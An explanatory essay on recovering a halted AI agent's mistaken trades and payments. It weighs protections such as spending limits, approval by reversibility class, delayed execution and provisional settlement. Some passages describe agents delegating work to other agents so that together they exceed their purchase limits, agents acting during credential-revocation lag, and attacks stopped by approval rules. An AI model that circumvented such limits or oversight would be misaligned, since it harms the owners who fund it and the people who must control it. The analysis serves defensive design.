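In urgent cases, courts can grant a temporary order without first telling the defendant, since a warning might prompt the defendant to move the money. Citibank could risk waiting six days because the recipients were established investment managers, whereas a stranger could empty an account in minutes.

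### Two years instead of thirty minutes

Courts allow far more time to file a claim than exchanges or banks do, but they also take far longer to decide it.

| Route | Time allowed to start | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|
| US stock exchange | 30 minutes after the trade | Usually 30 minutes after the request |
| ACH reversal | Five banking days after settlement | Usually days |
| Quoine and B2C2 | Usually years | Two years and ten months, with damages still undecided |
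| Citibank and Revlon's lenders | Usually years | Two years and four months |

Prices can change a great deal in that time. B2C2 wanted its bitcoin back, but bitcoin had risen so much by the time of the trial judgment that the judge refused to order Quoine to deliver it and left B2C2 to claim damages. If Citibank could have earned 2 percent a year on the $504 million still in dispute, the 28-month wait itself cost the bank about $23.5 million, before legal fees.

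For smaller errors, legal fees can make a good claim not worth pursuing. Suppose an owner has a 60 percent chance of recovering $50,000 in a case that would cost $40,000 in legal fees. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so the owner would spend $40,000 for an expected recovery of $30,000. A small-claims court is cheaper, but it can hear only claims below a fixed limit.

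Asking for the money before suing is therefore worthwhile, even when the recipient may have a defence. Citibank recovered about 43 percent of the principal this way, from lenders who might also have refused.

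## Which of a halted agent's transactions could be reversed: a worked example

Suppose a small company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers and invest its spare cash. One Tuesday in New York the agent starts making mistakes at 8:00 a.m., and an employee halts it at 8:40. By then it has done the following:

| Time | Transaction | At stake |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00–8:40 | Bought 10,000 shares at $44.80 when the market price was $40 | $48,000 overpaid |
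| 8:05 | Sent a second copy of a batch of payments, $5,000 each to 24 suppliers | $120,000 |
| 8:20 | Sent bitcoin to an address nobody recognises | $20,000 |
| 8:25 | Sent an instant transfer to the wrong supplier | $50,000 |
| 8:30 | Bought trade-fair tickets that nobody wants, with the company card | $900 |
| 8:35 | Sent stablecoins to another unknown address | $30,000 |

The company could lose up to $268,900. It has a right to recover part of that without the recipient's agreement. It can recover another part only if someone consents, and it probably cannot recover the rest.

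### A quarter of the share trades are too old to challenge

The agent made 100 trades of 100 shares each, one every 24 seconds, and paid 12 percent above the market price. An exchange can cancel a purchase of a $40 share at that hour if the price was at least 10 percent above the market, so every trade meets the price test.

The exchange must also receive the request within 30 minutes of each trade. If the company's broker files at 8:40, the request is too late for the 25 trades made before 8:10, which cover 2,500 shares and $12,000 of the overpayment. It is in time for the other 75 trades, which account for $36,000 of the overpayment.

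With each further minute of delay, another $1,200 of the overpayment becomes unrecoverable. If the employee takes four minutes to find the broker's number, ten more trades pass the request deadline, and the lost part of the overpayment rises to $16,800. The exchange could accept a late request only for a trade priced above $52.

Exchanges normally use the last sale before a trade as its reference price. From the second trade onward, that sale may have been the agent's own purchase at $44.80. If so, only the first trade would count as an error, and it is too old to challenge. The broker should therefore explain that one faulty program made all 100 trades and that the share was trading at $40 until the program started. Officials have some discretion at that hour, so this argument may well succeed, and the figures here assume that it does.

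The company still has 2,500 shares it cannot return. It can sell them immediately, because no exchange will cancel the purchases. If the best bid is $39.90, the sale brings in $99,750 for shares that cost $112,000. The $12,250 loss consists of the $12,000 overpayment and $250 from selling slightly below $40.

It has more reason to hold the other 7,500 until the exchange decides, because if it sold them and the exchange then cancelled the trade, it would be short. If the exchange rejects the request, selling all 10,000 shares at $39.90 would lose $49,000, and a sale that large before the market opens might well fetch a lower price.

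### Sorting the payments

The duplicate batch went through ACH. If the company's bank can no longer withdraw the file, the company can send 24 reversals without asking the suppliers. Suppose 22 succeed and recover $110,000, but the other two fail because the suppliers' accounts hold too little money. Those two suppliers want to keep the company as a customer, so they will probably agree to count the extra $5,000 each received toward later invoices.

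The instant transfer is harder to recover because the company's bank can only ask for the money back. A New York court would generally order the supplier to repay anything the company did not owe, but the case could take years, so a quick agreement with the supplier would be much better.

A chargeback is unlikely to work for the tickets, since the seller delivered what the agent ordered at the agreed price. The seller may still give a refund. If not, the company can resell the tickets, which is the same remedy as an offsetting trade. The company loses $400 if it resells them for $500.

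The stablecoin issuer could still freeze the tokens, but it will rarely do so for a mere mistake. The company can no longer stop the bitcoin transfer because the network has already recorded it. If the agent paid a high enough fee for the next block, the chance that the transfer would still be unrecorded after 20 minutes was e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 14 percent.

| Transaction | Amount | Recoverable | Whose decision |
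|---|---|---|---|
| 75 later share trades | $36,000 | By right | The exchange's |
| Duplicate batch | $120,000 | By right, if the money is still there | The suppliers' banks process the reversals |
| Instant transfer | $50,000 | By consent | The supplier's bank's, and often the supplier's |
| Tickets | $900 | By consent | The seller's |
| Stablecoins | $30,000 | By consent | The issuer's or the recipient's |
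| 25 earlier share trades | $12,000 | Not at all | Nobody's |
| Bitcoin | $20,000 | Not at all, in practice | Only the unknown recipient's |

The company can recover about 58 percent of the total by right and 30 percent by consent, but it cannot recover the other 12 percent. If the wrong supplier returns the $50,000 but the stablecoin issuer does not help, the company loses $62,650, including the cost of selling the 2,500 shares and the tickets. If the supplier also refuses, the loss is $112,650 until a court decides.

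If only one employee is available, they should call the broker first. Even with a 5 percent chance that the issuer would save the $30,000, asking it is worth $1,500 on average, and a delay in reaching the broker costs that much in 75 seconds. If two employees are available, the second should contact the issuer and then the bank.

### Effects that no reversal reaches

Recovering the money does not restore everyone to where they were at 8:00. If the dealer who sold the 7,500 shares has already bought replacements, the cancellation leaves the dealer with 7,500 surplus shares. Other traders may have seen the price of $44.80 and paid someone else $43.50 because they thought there was news. Those trades stand because they are below the $44 cutoff, even though the trades that misled the buyers no longer appear in the public record.

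The high price may also have triggered forced liquidations in other markets, as the mistaken SK Hynix sale did. A customer who had put up $1,000 of collateral to bet $10,000 on a fall in this share would have lost the collateral when the price rose by 12 percent. Cancelling the agent's purchases would not reopen that position.

The company's own missed payments can cause similar trouble. If it had $230,000 in its bank account, the batch and the instant transfer would leave $60,000, and a $90,000 loan instalment due at noon would fail. Even if the supplier returned the $50,000 on Wednesday, the instalment would still have been late. The company might owe a fee or have to pay a higher interest rate, and the lender might have the right to demand early repayment.

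The agent may also have sent the wrong supplier information along with the money. If it attached an invoice showing what the company pays one of that supplier's competitors, the supplier can return the full payment and still use that price in its next negotiation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that withdrawing access cannot recall information someone has already received.

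### Compensating actions in agent software

Getting an agent to undo its own mistakes is similar to a problem programmers have worked on since the 1980s. A database can completely undo a short task if one step fails, but it cannot easily do so with a task that takes hours and affects other people. Programmers therefore use an arrangement called a saga, in which each step of a long task has a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking, that the program carries out if a later step fails.

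Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply the idea to AI agents and sort the agents' actions into four groups. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is reversible, because the agent can delete it. Booking a ticket is compensable, because the agent can cancel it for a fee. Their examples of irreversible actions include a settled financial transaction. They argue that the cost of compensation depends on the action itself, so a more capable agent cannot avoid it. Only a change to the available tools, such as adding a way to cancel, can reduce it.

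The method was tested on agents whose instructions changed partway through a task. It goes back to the first step that conflicts with the new instructions, compensates for what followed and keeps the earlier work. In 1,008 runs, it did about as well as restarting from the beginning, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. However, the tools were simulated, and each was labelled with how reversible it was.

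Such labels are hard to write for real payments. The company can reverse its ACH batch even after settlement, though Zhai and colleagues would class a settled transaction as irreversible. Each share purchase could be challenged for only 30 minutes. An agent with a single label for "payments" would be wrong about several of the company's six problems, so a useful label has to name the payment system and the deadline.

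Rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier state, is also rare in research on agents. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost. The count combines restoring the agent's own records, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think it almost certainly overstates how many works can undo outside effects. They describe their figures as estimates, not a census, but they searched specifically for work on rollback, so they are unlikely to have missed a large body of it.

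*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a more secure version of OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that gave away $450,000 as a tip. This version adds approval queues and a buffer from which it can roll back transactions. Metere compared it with 11 other projects and found rollback in none of them. The buffer can restore what the software controls, but it cannot make a bank or a stranger return money.

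An undo can work as intended and still do damage. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had an agent edit a file, let someone else edit it afterwards, and then restored the saved original. This removed the agent's change but also erased the other person's work in every test. A more careful method kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and stopped without restoring anything when they were on the same line. The dealer with 7,500 surplus shares is in much the same position as the person whose edit was erased.

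### Limits on spending and on the number of actions

Much of the damage is hard to undo, so the example is worth repeating with protections in place. The first is a $25,000 daily limit on share purchases. Each trade costs $4,480, so the limit allows five and blocks the sixth at 8:02. The company overpays by $2,400 instead of $48,000.

But those five trades are also the first to become too old to challenge. If nobody sees an alert until 8:40, the company can challenge none of them, whereas in the original case it could still challenge 75. The company is still much better off with the limit, but it can recover the $2,400 only if someone responds by about 8:30. A maximum price of $41 on the order would have prevented all the trades.

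The limit also has to apply to all copies of the agent combined. If ten copies each had a separate limit of $25,000, they could spend up to $250,000 of the company's money. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two others, each with the same permission. Together they buy two items, though neither exceeds its own limit. The remedy is a shared limit from which each agent must reserve its share before it buys.

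A limit on the number of actions also helps when withdrawing an agent's access takes time. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) considers an agent whose credentials keep working for up to a minute after the owner withdraws them. The agent can take *v* × *T* unauthorised actions, where *v* is its speed in actions per second and *T* is the number of seconds until the credentials stop working. At 100 actions a second, that makes 6,000 in a minute.

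If each credential instead allows at most *n* actions before the agent must request a new one, the agent can take no more than *n* unauthorised actions, however fast it works. Parakhin simulated this with *n* set to 50, and the agent took exactly 50. With an immediate cancellation, the agent took 500 actions during a short network delay.

The company's agent, trading every 24 seconds, would make only two or three more purchases in a minute. An agent making 100 purchases a second could make 6,000, overpaying by $2.88 million at $480 a trade. A limit of 50 purchases would keep the overpayment to $24,000. These results are theoretical and assume that the broker's system enforces the limit. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so several copies of the agent could still cause a large loss together.

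### Asking before an irreversible action

A second protection is to require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi propose five Reversibility Classes, each with a default rule. The table's last column applies them to the company's agent.

| Class | Test | Default rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Looking up a share price |
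| R1, restorable | The earlier state is saved, the agent can restore it, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then report | Editing a private spreadsheet |
| R2, compensable | A further step gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Buying refundable tickets |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Sending the instant transfer |
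| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the action or compensate for it | Never act alone | Sending the bitcoin |

Sending information to an outsider belongs in the highest class, even if the agent can delete the message later. The invoice that went to the wrong supplier would therefore have needed approval even without the $50,000.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools, the functions an agent can call, on 20 servers that connect agents to other software. They rated 333 tools as having no effect and 115 as irreversible, which is more than half of those that change anything. These ratings are drafts prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed the ratings for 148 tools, also with AI assistance, and agreed with 75 but rated 67 tools as less reversible than the drafts did. The drafts may therefore overstate how reversible the tools are, though some disagreements came from unclear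 definitions.

The main drawback is the number of approval requests. Using recordings of agents at work, the researchers counted 1,904 requests that their system would have made in 1,209 harmless runs. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request.

A simpler rule that asks before every change would have produced 1,895 requests, so sorting by reversibility did not save the user any work, but it did catch more attacks. In 29 runs where the researchers could trace an attack to a particular action, their system would have stopped all 29 actions and the simpler rule 18. The system caught the other 11 because it treated web page visits as a possible way for data to leak. Another rule, which asked only about high-severity actions, made 1,087 requests and stopped 9 of the 29.

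These were old recordings of a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody answered the requests. They show how often the system would interrupt someone, but not whether that person would make good decisions. Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that their system reduces harm in practice.

If the company required approval for each of the 100 share trades, its employee would get a request every 24 seconds for 40 minutes, and hardly anyone would examine them all. Approving the whole order once, with a total and a maximum price, would be more useful and would leave the employee more attention for the instant transfer and the two crypto payments.

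### Waiting before a payment leaves

Delayed execution needs less attention from people, because a payment goes ahead unless someone stops it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on a blockchain that adds a block every 12 seconds. Trades above $10,000 must wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, while an order withdrawing the agent's permission becomes final in about 20 blocks, or 4 minutes.

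Suppose the agent submits a $50,000 trade and the owner withdraws its permission five blocks later. The withdrawal is final at block 25 and stops the trade. If the owner acts at block 50, the withdrawal is not final until about block 70, and the trade may already have gone through. The trade is delayed by 64 blocks (about 13 minutes) and a withdrawal takes about 20 blocks to become final, so to be safe the owner has to act within 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes. The paper's formal proof does not appear to account for this, because it assumes any withdrawal during the delay is early enough.

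With a 13-minute delay, the company could have stopped only the stablecoins at 8:40, because the agent sent them at 8:35. The batch, the bitcoin and the instant transfer would already have gone. An hour's delay would have let the company stop all four. The $10,000 threshold would also have missed the share purchases, because each was for only $4,480. A threshold for delays should therefore apply to the combined value of the agent's recent transactions, including the payments within a batch.

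Delaying payment costs little for most bills. At 5 percent annual interest, holding $50,000 for an hour costs about 29 cents. The company might occasionally miss a discount, or a supplier might wait for the money before releasing goods, so it needs a way to approve urgent payments immediately. Delay is less suitable for trading. If the share price moves by 0.5 percent in an hour, an order for 10,000 shares at $40 becomes $2,000 cheaper or more expensive, and an agent that trades on short-lived price differences could no longer do its job.

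### Payments that stay provisional

Provisional settlement goes further by leaving a payment open to reversal after it is made. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) specifies a system that checks whether an agent did what its owner asked before a payment becomes final. The paper notes that an agent with valid permission can pay an honest merchant who delivers exactly what it ordered, and still harm its owner by ordering the wrong thing. The company's tickets fit this description.

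In RAILS, a payment becomes final only when four conditions hold:

- The evidence meets a minimum standard that the parties agreed in advance.
- The system's confidence in its decision is high enough.
- The checkers have no unresolved disagreement.
- The period for appeals has ended.

The agent's own statement is the weakest kind of evidence, and a signed receipt from an uninvolved outside system is stronger. If the company had required at least such a receipt, the agent's statement that it had paid the right supplier would not have been enough to release the $50,000.

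The amount of checking depends on a risk score based on six factors, including the sum of money involved, how clear the instructions were and how reversible the action is.

| Risk | Checks | Settlement | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One automatic check | Immediate | None |
| Moderate | Adds a check of whether the result fits the request | Short appeal period | Small |
| Elevated | Several independent checks | Money held until confirmation | Moderate |
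| Critical | Adds a human arbiter | Extended delay | Full |

The lowest band exists because agents act in seconds, and de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan accept that a slow check would be unworkable for ordinary purchases. The weakness is that a $900 ticket purchase, the kind of mistake the system is meant to catch, would quite possibly fall into this band and settle at once.

RAILS is a specification, and its central guarantee, that no significant payment rests on evidence below the agreed minimum, follows almost directly from its definitions, as the paper acknowledges. It assumes that the checkers report honestly which evidence they used. It also requires payment systems that can reverse a provisional payment, which neither FedNow nor Bitcoin can do. On those systems, a third party would have to hold the money and send it on once the four conditions were met, so the supplier would simply wait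 longer to be paid.

If nobody noticed the errors until 10:00, after a one-hour delay had ended, the company could still recover the $50,000 under three days of provisional settlement. The supplier bears part of the cost, because it loses about $33 in interest, at 8 percent a year, by waiting three days for the money. If it ships the goods straight away, it also risks losing the payment, which is the risk that finality rules were meant to remove. Provisional settlement therefore seems most suitable for large payments to new suppliers, where errors are more likely and both sides have time to agree terms.

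### What the protections save and cost

In the second run, the company applies the $25,000 limit on shares and delays large bank payments by an hour. A person must approve every crypto transfer, and the agent may spend up to $1,000 a week on the card without asking. Nobody looks at the alerts until 8:40.

| Transaction | Second run | Loss, first run | Loss, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | The limit stops the agent after five trades | $12,250 | $2,450 |
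| Duplicate batch | Still waiting at 8:40 | $0 | $0 |
| Instant transfer | Still waiting at 8:40 | $0, if the supplier agrees | $0 |
| Tickets | Within the card budget | $400 | $400 |
| Stablecoins | Waiting for approval | $30,000 | $0 |
| Bitcoin | Waiting for approval | $20,000 | $0 |
| Total | | $62,650 | $2,850 |

The protections save about $60,000, and the company no longer depends on the supplier's goodwill for another $50,000. They also prevent most of the side effects. The loan instalment goes through at noon, and if the agent sends the invoice only with the payment, the wrong supplier never sees it. Five mistaken trades will disturb the share price much less than a hundred would.

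If such a morning has a 10 percent chance of occurring each year, the protections are worth about $6,000 a year. An approval request that takes an employee two minutes costs $2 at $60 an hour, so the company breaks even at 3,000 requests a year, or about 12 every working day. An agent that pays 200 bills a day would far exceed that if it requested approval for each one. A rule that sends only crypto transfers and payments to new suppliers to a person might produce two or three requests a day.

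The calculation assumes that the employee will recognise a bad payment, but employees can miss one, as happened when Citibank mistakenly sent money to Revlon's lenders. A request to approve the $50,000 transfer should show the sum and the payee next to the invoice, and state that the company will need the supplier's consent to get the money back.
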